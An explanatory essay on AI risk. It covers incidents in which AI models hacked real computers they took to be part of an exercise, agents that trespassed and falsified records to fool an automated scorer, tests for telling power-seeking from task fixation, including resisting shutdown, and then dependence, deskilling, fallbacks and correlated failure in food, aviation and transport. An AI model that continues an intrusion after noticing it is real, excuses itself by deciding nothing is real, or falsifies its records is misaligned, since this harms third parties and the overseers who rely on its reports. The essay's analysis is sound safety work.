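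Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. The models were looking for a hidden piece of information on fictional companies' computers, and they mistook the real computers they found for part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs but carried on. In two of them, it did so because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and published the software, which ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded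 that its target was real.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for most of the conduct, just as a locksmith whose employer sends him to the wrong house is not a burglar. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the model continued after noticing the mistake. Mythos 5's reasoning is also worrying, because a model that can convince itself that nothing is real can use that belief to excuse its conduct in any situation. Anthropic sees some sign that newer models respond better, but admits that three unplanned incidents can't establish a trend.

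### What the developers conclude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as posing "very low alignment risk", and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The card is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the three intrusions. None of the intrusions involved either model, so they don't refute the card's findings, but they show that a company can test its models extensively and still miss, for months, what some of them did during the tests.

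*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique of an earlier card, gives reasons for caution about such verdicts. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down. Developers may underestimate how often a model realises it is being evaluated. When the graders are mostly models from the same family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

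OpenAI's record since the attack is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stronger protections against harmful hacking by the model, whether caused by misuse or misalignment, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI considers Astra its most aligned model so far, and that in the company's own tests Astra stayed within its authorised scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, which makes the improvement harder to verify.

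In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Better behaviour in one version evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next. OpenAI also acted on the bad result before release, which people who hold the necessity claim would have to regard as only a delay.

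### Telling power-seeking from task fixation

An agent with *task fixation* breaks rules when it thinks this will help it finish its current task. An agent that seeks power as a means gathers access, resources or influence because they may be useful later, for this task or another. The two can look identical during a hard task, so a test has to change the circumstances to tell them apart.

| Change | An agent fixated on its task | An agent seeking power as a means |
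|---|---|---|
| Offer an easy, permitted solution | Takes it and stops trespassing | Takes it but goes on gathering access |
| Offer access that can't help with the task | Ignores it | Accepts it if the cost is low |
| Announce that the task is over | Gives up what it acquired | Keeps or hides some of it |
| Announce a shutdown after the task | Doesn't resist | Resists if it would lose future influence |

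In the Hugging Face transcripts, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, which suggests that impossible tasks led to much of the trespassing. Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs so that others could learn from the result. An agent that put its own survival first would not do that. But a group whose members make such sacrifices to increase its abilities could still be seeking power.

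Concealment is another clue, because an agent that wants to keep its power has a reason to hide it from people who could take it away. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Whenever Wijk and colleagues found an agent's reasons for this, the agent was trying to deceive the automated scorer. They found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, but they searched the transcripts with AI tools, which they warn could have missed something.

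Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time, probably because an outside process ended them. As a result, nobody saw whether they would have given up their access after finishing their tasks, which would have been the most informative thing to observe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused its behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on.

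Researchers could answer some of this by repeating the exercise in a sealed environment where every task has a permitted solution. If the trespassing almost disappeared, task fixation would explain most of what happened in July. AISI's runs suggest that some trespassing would remain. Researchers could then tell any agents that still trespassed that they had passed, and see what they did with the access they still had.

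## How can dependence on AI cause harm when no system is hostile?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do. An AI system can also harm people while doing just what they asked, if they rely on it so heavily that they can't cope when it stops or starts making mistakes. This can happen without anyone intending it, through a series of decisions that each seem sensible at the time.

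Imagine a company that maintains the lifts in a city. Its planners used to decide which lifts needed attention first, but an AI system now does this more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. The planners check its lists for a while but rarely change anything. After a few years they are out of practice, and the company lets most of them go because their checks seem to add little. It also stops keeping the records they worked from. A manager still signs the list every morning, but she can't tell whether it is any good. By then, turning the system off would leave the company without a schedule for weeks.

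### How skills fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the people who are supposed to step in when a machine fails tend to be badly prepared. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the remaining tasks, mostly watching the machine and taking over in an emergency.

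An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Skills like this deteriorate without practice, which researchers call *deskilling*, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine do the work may have become a novice again. When he takes over, he can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsiness. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

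Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an emergency alarm doesn't have that time.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that the supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by doing it, and warned that later generations would not have their skills. The first years after automation can therefore make people seem better able to cope without the machine than later generations will be.

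Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

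Her argument is based on studies of industrial control, and not all of it applies to AI. A lift planner doesn't need an operator's sense of timing, but he does need knowledge he can recall under pressure, and he can lose that knowledge in the same way.

Practice can slow the decline in operators' skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or train on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene. A finance department is likely to see less need for that training, because human backup looks more wasteful the better the machine works.

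### Why organisations cut the fallback

A *fallback* consists of people, equipment or procedures that can take over when an automated system stops. It costs money every year and in most years does nothing visible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how competition pushes companies to spend less on such precautions. Before the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the company running the pesticide plant had neglected maintenance and staff training as its profits fell. Automation didn't cause that disaster, but a company that keeps twenty idle planners in reserve faces the same temptation to cut spending, especially if its rivals keep none.

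In *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition), the sociologist Charles Perrow calls a system *tightly coupled* when its processes can't be delayed, must happen in a fixed order and leave little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. When part of such a system fails, people mostly have to rely on whatever the designers prepared, whereas in a loosely coupled system they can often improvise a substitute. Organisations therefore make their systems more tightly coupled when they cut spare staff and stock, or when they replace a weekly human decision with an automatic one every second.

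Perrow's other concern is *interactive complexity*, in which separate small failures combine in ways nobody expected. His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Ohio University's *Book Review* of the first edition retells. When the normal cooling failed, emergency pumps started, and an operator confirmed that they were running. But maintenance workers had left the valves in front of the pumps closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two warning lights. The staff took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed. Meanwhile, another light indicated that the control system had signaled a relief valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

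Perrow thinks accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so he calls them "normal" even when they are rare. Adding backups may not help, because every extra component adds ways for failures to combine. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he concluded that some systems with catastrophic potential are too dangerous to exist.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of his diagnosis but consider his conclusion too pessimistic. Besides adding backups, engineers can make a system safer by simplifying it or loosening the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. This is a good answer to the claim that accidents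 are inevitable. But the paper also explains that engineers choose tightly coupled designs because they often do more and work more efficiently, so safer designs face the same budget pressure as the idle planners.

### The price of switching a system off

As people's skills fade and fallbacks disappear, they lose more by switching an AI system off, and this changes what a sensible overseer will do.

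Suppose the lift company's manager begins to suspect a fault in the system. Let $p$ be the probability that the system will cause harm if she leaves it on, $H$ the size of that harm, and $C$ the cost of withdrawal. If switching it off would prevent the harm, she should do so when

$$pH > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose a manager must decide whether to turn off an AI system that does her company's planning and might be dangerous. To use invented numbers, leaving a dangerous system on causes a loss of 100. While the company still has its human planners, turning the system off causes a loss of 5, so she should do it if she is more than 5% sure that the system is dangerous. After the planners have gone, turning it off causes a loss of 60, so she should do it only if she is more than 60% sure. If she is 50% sure, she will leave it on and accept an expected loss of 50 rather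 than a certain loss of 60. If turning it off caused a loss of more than 100, she would leave it on even if she were certain that it was dangerous.

The system is no more dangerous than before, and the manager is making the best choice among the options her company has left her. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general case, in which an organisation keeps the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but finds it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative. They add that switching off a system may come too late if people or other software have already acted on its output.

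Dependence also makes it harder to estimate $p$. People who no longer do the work are less likely to recognise a bad result, so the manager needs stronger evidence just as she becomes less able to gather it. Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct, so she thought automatic systems should fail obviously.

Sienicki and Sienicki say a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. The lift manager has the authority, but her signature adds little protection, and an inspector who checked only whether a person approves every schedule would miss the problem.

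### When everyone uses the same system

The problems described so far affect only one company. *Correlated failure* occurs when many organisations fail at once because they share a system or supplier.

As a second illustration, suppose ten suppliers provide a city with something essential, and each is out of action in 1% of weeks. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in the same week is

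$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20},$$

which is so small that nobody would ever see it happen. If all ten run on one system and fail only when it does, the probability is 1%, or about one week every two years. Yet the average number of suppliers out of action is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 per week, in both cases.

An auditor who checked the ten suppliers one at a time would find each out of action in 1% of weeks, whether they were independent or shared one system. Customers might even prefer the shared system, because 99% of weeks pass without any trouble. With independent suppliers, at least one is out of action in 9.6% of weeks, but usually only one, and the other nine can cover for it. When the shared system fails, all ten stop at once and none can cover for the others.

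Real suppliers are never fully independent, because a storm or a power cut can stop them all. If that happened in one week in 10,000, it would cause almost all the weeks in which all ten failed, but those weeks would still be only about a hundredth as common as with the shared system. A shared system may also be more reliable than the ones it replaces. If it failed in only 0.1% of weeks, the average number of failures would fall tenfold, and the city might reasonably accept the risk if it could get through a week without supplies.

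Shared systems can also do harm without breaking down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied algorithmic monoculture, in which decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

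If two firms hire in turn from the same applicants and both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm gets its own evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm has already hired that person. This independent assessment can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for some algorithms, each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither used it. The proof assumes two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Second, a firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

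Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1. Human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and an algorithm does so 60% of the time, with errors that follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. If both firms use their own evaluators, each gets a hire worth 2.241 on average. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 2.277 and its rival's falls to 2.229. The rival then does better by switching too, but this leaves both firms with an average of 2.236, less than the 2.241 they started with.

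The loss is only about a quarter of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models. Harm to individuals may therefore be a stronger reason for concern than average losses. A candidate whom the shared algorithm wrongly ranks last can't get a different ranking by applying to another firm that uses it.

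Whether today's AI models really make the same mistakes is partly a question of measurement. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on the same model made forecasts. If $N$ forecasters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation was about 0.68, so ten agents were worth only about 1.4. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

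Buying AI from different companies may not protect much against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some answers may have leaked into the models' training data, which could affect those figures. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance would predict, even if they have no flaw in common. High correlations therefore don't prove that the models share a defect, but a second model is still little help in checking the first on the hard questions. A person or a different method that might get those questions right would be a more useful check.

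Developers can make AI models more varied without giving up accuracy. Earlier studies reviewed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) found that many equally accurate models can give different answers in individual cases. But ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless developers deliberately aim for it.

### Electricity, specialists and AI

People already depend on things they can't replace. Few city dwellers could heat their homes without gas or electricity, or grow enough to eat, and hardly anyone can remove an appendix. Yet people today are much better off than those who had to do everything for themselves. If dependence on AI is similar, it may be worth accepting for a better life.

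This objection is right that dependence isn't harm in itself. The lift company's customers may be safer with the AI system than they were with the planners, even counting the occasional bad week. Lost skills, expensive withdrawal and shared failures aren't new either. A blackout, for example, can stop a whole city. But AI combines features that electricity and human specialists mostly have separately.

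| | Electricity | Human specialists | A widely used AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes judgements for people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failures are easy to notice | Usually | Often not | Often not |
| One fault can affect many sectors at once | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| People keep the skill in question | Engineers can run the grid | Specialists practise and train successors | Only if somebody goes on doing the work |

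A bad recommendation from an AI can look exactly like a good one, so people may not notice the failure as they would a power cut. Specialists make hidden mistakes too, but they trained in different places and often disagree, so a second opinion may catch the error. If thousands of offices ask one model, they may all get the same wrong answer at once, and the backup may run on that model as well. Delegating to AI may also leave nobody with the skill, whereas a specialist would still have it.

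Institutions may adapt to AI, as they have to earlier hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards and professional practices for managing danger. They take this as evidence that improvement is possible, but it can't show whether safeguards will arrive in time. Institutions may have less time with AI, because a firm can adopt a new model in an afternoon, whereas electricity spread over decades.

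Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "gradual slide into dependence" in which people hand over more and more work for convenience. As AI makes society more complicated, people need still more AI to manage it. Eventually they have little reason to learn anything difficult and lose their understanding of how civilisation works. Hendrycks and colleagues call this state *enfeeblement* and compare it with the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after people who have forgotten how to look after themselves.

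This account describes a scenario without estimating how likely it is. Its weakest step is the assumption that people will stop learning once they no longer need to. Many people still play chess although computers beat them easily. But hobbies may not preserve the skills a society needs in an emergency, because few people will practise repairing a power grid for pleasure. Whether a society could also lose its influence in this way is a separate question.

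### Why dependence makes a hostile system more dangerous

Each of these weaknesses would also help an AI that did want power, or a person who misused one. Suppose warning signs raise the manager's suspicion of a hostile system by ten percentage points a month. She would switch it off after about two weeks if she still had her planners, but would wait six months if she didn't. During that time, the system would only have to keep her in doubt, not resist shutdown. Russell's coffee robot would likewise have little reason to disable its off switch if people depended on the robot too much to switch it off.

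Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an easy way to turn off an AI that helps run a power grid is itself a threat to reliability, so people may not even want one. Zador's argument that a robot would fear retaliation is also weaker if retaliating would cut off people's own electricity.

A person could exploit the same dependence without any misaligned AI. If losing the system would leave its users 60 worse off, whoever controls it can threaten to withdraw it and demand almost that much to keep it running. That would be domination, even though the users had drifted into it without the AI pursuing it. An outsider who broke into a system shared by ten suppliers would control all ten, whereas separate systems would require ten break-ins.

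An attacker has far less leverage over people who rely on a useful system if they can easily switch to a fallback. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without forcing any outside customer to find a replacement, because it had not yet released the model. Had the same test result come a year after release, the decision could have been much harder.

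## What happens when food supply and transport rely on automated systems?

People have much more time to deal with a failure in food supply than in air travel. A household with a full cupboard can manage for several days if the local supermarket's ordering system stops, but an aircraft in flight has only a few hours of fuel. The harm depends largely on whether people can find another way to do the failed system's job before time runs out.

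Attackers, broken equipment and ordinary software caused most of the failures so far. These cases are good evidence about fallbacks, because a warehouse clerk who can't take orders on paper can't process them when a program stops, whether or not that program is AI. But they provide little evidence about how often AI will fail or about AI mistakes that nobody notices.

### From farm to shop

Companies now use AI at most stages of the British food system, according to official reviews that Mohammed Alzuhair draws on in an article republished by SciTechDaily. It helps farmers decide when to plant and water, forecasts demand, decides which shipments go first and manages stock. Alzuhair agrees that such tools have reduced losses and improved yields. But a mistake does more damage when a system is used more widely. A bad watering schedule may spoil one farm's crop, but if a supermarket chain's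 forecast of bread sales is 20% too low everywhere, all its shops run short on the same day, even though no system has gone down.

The best-known failures in food supply have been attacks on ordinary computers. On 30 May 2021 the meat company JBS found that criminals had broken into its network and were demanding a ransom. It halted work at plants in the United States, Canada and Australia, though the animals, staff and machinery were all there. JBS had backups and was running normally again within about four days, but it still paid the criminals $11 million. The company said it had lost less than a day's production, so most shoppers noticed little.

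The attack on United Natural Foods, a large American distributor, lasted longer. The company found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut down its systems the next day. It supplies tens of thousands of shops, including Whole Foods, and some of them soon had empty shelves. Staff shipped some orders using manual workarounds, and the main ordering systems came back about three weeks after the attack. The company estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

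In October 2026, hackers destroyed food in French supermarkets by taking over the refrigeration. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that they raised temperatures to 50°C for about six hours in about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. They got in through internet-connected controllers that let contractors monitor the fridges remotely, and set off long defrosting cycles. The manufacturer Danfoss said that most of its affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

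A hack of the French supermarket chain Intermarché hit about 300 shops, and the chain put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a day. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that one manager in Normandy had his fridges running again the same day, but he had thrown out €3,000 worth of products and expected restocking to take nearly a week. Even a total of €20 million would average about €67,000 per shop, so either the Normandy shop lost less than average or the chain's figure includes other losses, such as damaged equipment and missed sales.

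French shoppers' main fallback was the 93% of supermarkets that the hackers hadn't touched. Those shops could help because they didn't all use the same vulnerable controllers. If they had, supermarkets across the country would have failed together.

France blames Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators found Farsi words, internet addresses linked to Iran and methods that matched the unit's earlier campaigns. Iran denies any role (*The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks*, The Irish Times, 2026).

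Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence in the week of the attack, and the evidence since then is only suggestive. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Anthropic's Claude, but no proof that the model was involved. It also describes a test in which the security company Claroty used AI to reproduce about six months of research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes. This suggests AI could help attackers who know little about refrigeration, although Claroty already knew there was something to find. The hackers behind the attack in France may not have needed that help. In The Straits Times' *French officials suspect Iran is behind refrigerator hacks, sources say*, a Reuters report, experts say the attack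 looked easy.

### Food that is there but can't move

Alzuhair is more concerned about food that stays edible but can't leave the warehouse. He argues that a shipment now moves only if digital systems can verify it, because otherwise nobody can release, insure or legally sell it. Companies abandon manual procedures to save money and stop training staff to override the software. If the approval system fails, drivers wait beside loaded lorries. Within days the digital records no longer match what is on the shelves, and after about 72 hours people have to intervene manually, which they may no longer know how to do. He presents this scenario as a stress test rather than a prediction.

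The attacks on JBS and United Natural Foods support the first part of Alzuhair's argument. Both companies had food or animals on site but couldn't process or ship them normally because their computers were down. The attacks fit the last part less well. United Natural Foods moved some goods by hand before its systems returned, and Alzuhair himself reports that some Australian farmers overrode the systems during the JBS attack. Manual skills had not disappeared in 2021 or 2025, though he may still be right about the trend.

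His figure of 72 hours is less convincing. He says it rests on previous incidents but doesn't say which, and the same limit can hardly apply to both fresh fish and tinned beans. The figure is best read as a planning assumption.

People also made the approval rules and can suspend them. In an emergency, a government could let lorries leave without the usual digital paperwork. But some approvals protect customers. If a batch of chicken is under recall and the recall records are offline, a manager who releases everything may poison people. She needs to know which checks concern safety and which exist only for billing, and to have another way to make the safety checks. AI could make this harder. When an ordinary program blocks a pallet, staff can often find the missing entry in the pallet's record. When a model ranks thousands of shipments, there may be no reason for the ranking that a clerk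 can check, and a clerk who doesn't understand the ranking can't reproduce it on paper.

A distributor could find out how much it depends on its approval software by trying to send out one day's deliveries with the software switched off. Until companies run such tests and publish the results, the claim that manual procedures have lapsed across the food system remains plausible but unproven.

### Pilots and autopilots

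Automation has a longer history in aviation than in food supply, and it is better documented because investigators examine every major crash. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the pilots had to fly by hand. According to the final report (2012) of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

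The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The pilots still had a working aircraft, but they had never trained to fly one by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted in 1983, since control returned to the pilots when flying was hardest. Lack of practice was only part of the cause, though. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, so it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

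Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS was ordinary software following fixed rules. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the first crew was trying to counteract a system it didn't know existed.

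A different crew had met the same fault on the same Indonesian aircraft a day earlier. Those pilots switched off the motor moving the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely, so the fallback could work. Boeing had told airlines about the switches before the Ethiopian crash, and the pilots used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. A fallback procedure that works in calm conditions may be physically impossible to carry out in the emergency it was written for.

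The two accidents show that a human in the seat is a weak safeguard if nobody has trained that person for the particular way the machine fails. They don't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, and airliners became far safer during the decades in which they became more automated. The accidents are also limited evidence of how AI would behave in a cockpit.

### One fault, many organisations

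After the second crash, regulators grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and airlines could fly other models in the meantime. They had no such choice on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, and staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while several of its rivals recovered much sooner. An ordinary programming mistake that had nothing to do with AI caused this correlated failure.

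AI may make such failures more common even when it works properly. Daily Sabah reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI tools find software flaws so quickly that companies face growing pressure to fix them before attackers exploit them. Faster repairs leave less time for testing. CrowdStrike's update was itself meant to improve protection against attacks.

On 13 November 2026 a network failure stopped flight departures across the United States for more than four hours. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress. Bedford said a technician in Arkansas was installing a router on a new fibre-optic line and didn't know it had a fault. The technician forced the installation through, and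 a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line across the network.

The companies involved dispute who was to blame, but none of their accounts involves AI. The contractor, L3Harris, says two types of router were incompatible. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says the device worked as the installer had configured it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble.

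Some people had suspected that AI caused the ground stop. The Indian Express' *US flights resume after longest nationwide ground stop since 9/11* reports that three days earlier the FAA had extended SMART, an AI-assisted flight-planning tool, to all 22 of its regional control centres. The company behind SMART denied any connection in Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), and no official has named the tool as a cause. No one has shown that the timing was more than a coincidence, so the ground stop is not evidence of how reliable SMART is.

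When an overloaded network disrupted US air traffic control, radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres, on both the main and backup lines. Controllers never lost radar or radio completely, according to Hindustan Times' *Overloaded network that grounded US flights*, and they used what still worked to land the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air. Holding other flights on the ground gave them fewer aircraft to handle. This fallback kept people alive but caused a day of disruption. More than 1.5 million passengers had been due to leave after 4 p.m. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives two counts of cancellations, 9,132 and about 12,462, though not all of them resulted from the order to hold flights.

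A smaller failure in Dallas in September 2025 had already exposed the same weakness. Two cut cables affected both the primary and the secondary data paths, and departures from the city's two main airports stopped for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that, according to the FAA, L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked. The FAA found another way to release flights, but American Airlines called it extremely slow. A written plan would have listed two data paths and a manual procedure, but these did not prevent the long delays.

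### Driverless cars

AI already drives some cars itself, and the evidence on everyday safety is encouraging. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, published a peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one behind the wheel through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and calculated how often people crash in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

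Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death were 85% less frequent. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types studied.

These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the study has limits. Employees of the company whose cars it assessed wrote it, though outsiders can check the crash reports. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would compare better. The mileage is also too small to support firm conclusions about deaths alone. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so even at the human rate one would expect only about 0.7 deaths over this distance. An average over ordinary days also doesn't show how a fleet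 behaves in an emergency that affects all its cars at once.

Such an emergency occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote employee to confirm that this was right. According to Waymo, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed. Cars stood at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

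Broken equipment started the trouble, but the AI drivers' reliance on human help made it worse. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help from an employee every 100 minutes. On average, ten employees are busy. If a power cut means each car needs that minute of help every ten minutes, the company needs a hundred. A support team that is more than large enough on an ordinary day can be far too small when every car needs help for the same reason. Human drivers didn't have this problem because they could decide what to do on their own.

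### Fewer injuries against rarer, larger failures

Waymo's cars failed in San Francisco mostly by stopping. A stopped car can delay an ambulance or trap a passenger in traffic, but it is much less dangerous than one that speeds through a red light. To judge whether the everyday benefit of self-driving cars is worth the risk, we can estimate how much harm a simultaneous failure would have to cause to outweigh that benefit.

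About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars halved this number, a smaller reduction than Waymo's results show for serious injuries, they would save 20,000 lives a year, or 200,000 in a decade. A once-a-decade failure would have to kill that many people to cancel the gain. If 100 million cars used the same system, that would be one death for every 500 cars. A failure that only stopped the cars would kill far fewer. A bad update that made cars misread junctions at speed might kill that many if it reached every car before anyone noticed. CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers in little over an hour. A company could make such a disaster much less likely by sending each update to a small share of its cars first.

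On these figures, the case for driverless cars is strong as long as people can still get around without them. San Francisco's passengers could walk, take a bus or call a taxi with a human driver. The case would weaken if cities closed their other transport services or if most people no longer learned to drive. If the fleet then stopped for a week, nurses could not get to hospitals and children could not get to school.

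Driverless lorries could connect this problem with the one that worries Alzuhair. If they carried most of a country's food and all stopped for a week, supermarkets would run out of fresh produce long before the week ended. Human drivers could cover some of the routes if enough of them still held licences and some lorries could still be driven manually.

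## What happens when medicine and law rely on automated systems?

Doctors, judges and benefits officers use automated systems largely to help them make judgements, and a wrong judgement is easier to miss than an empty shelf or a stopped car. A patient whose doctor misreads a scan as clear goes home relieved. Someone who gets a wrong debt notice may assume the government has better records than they do. The harm in these fields therefore often comes from mistaken decisions that nobody challenges, and it can continue for years without any technical fault in the system.

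### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Doctors who find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, prevent more cancers. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors used to this help performed without it.

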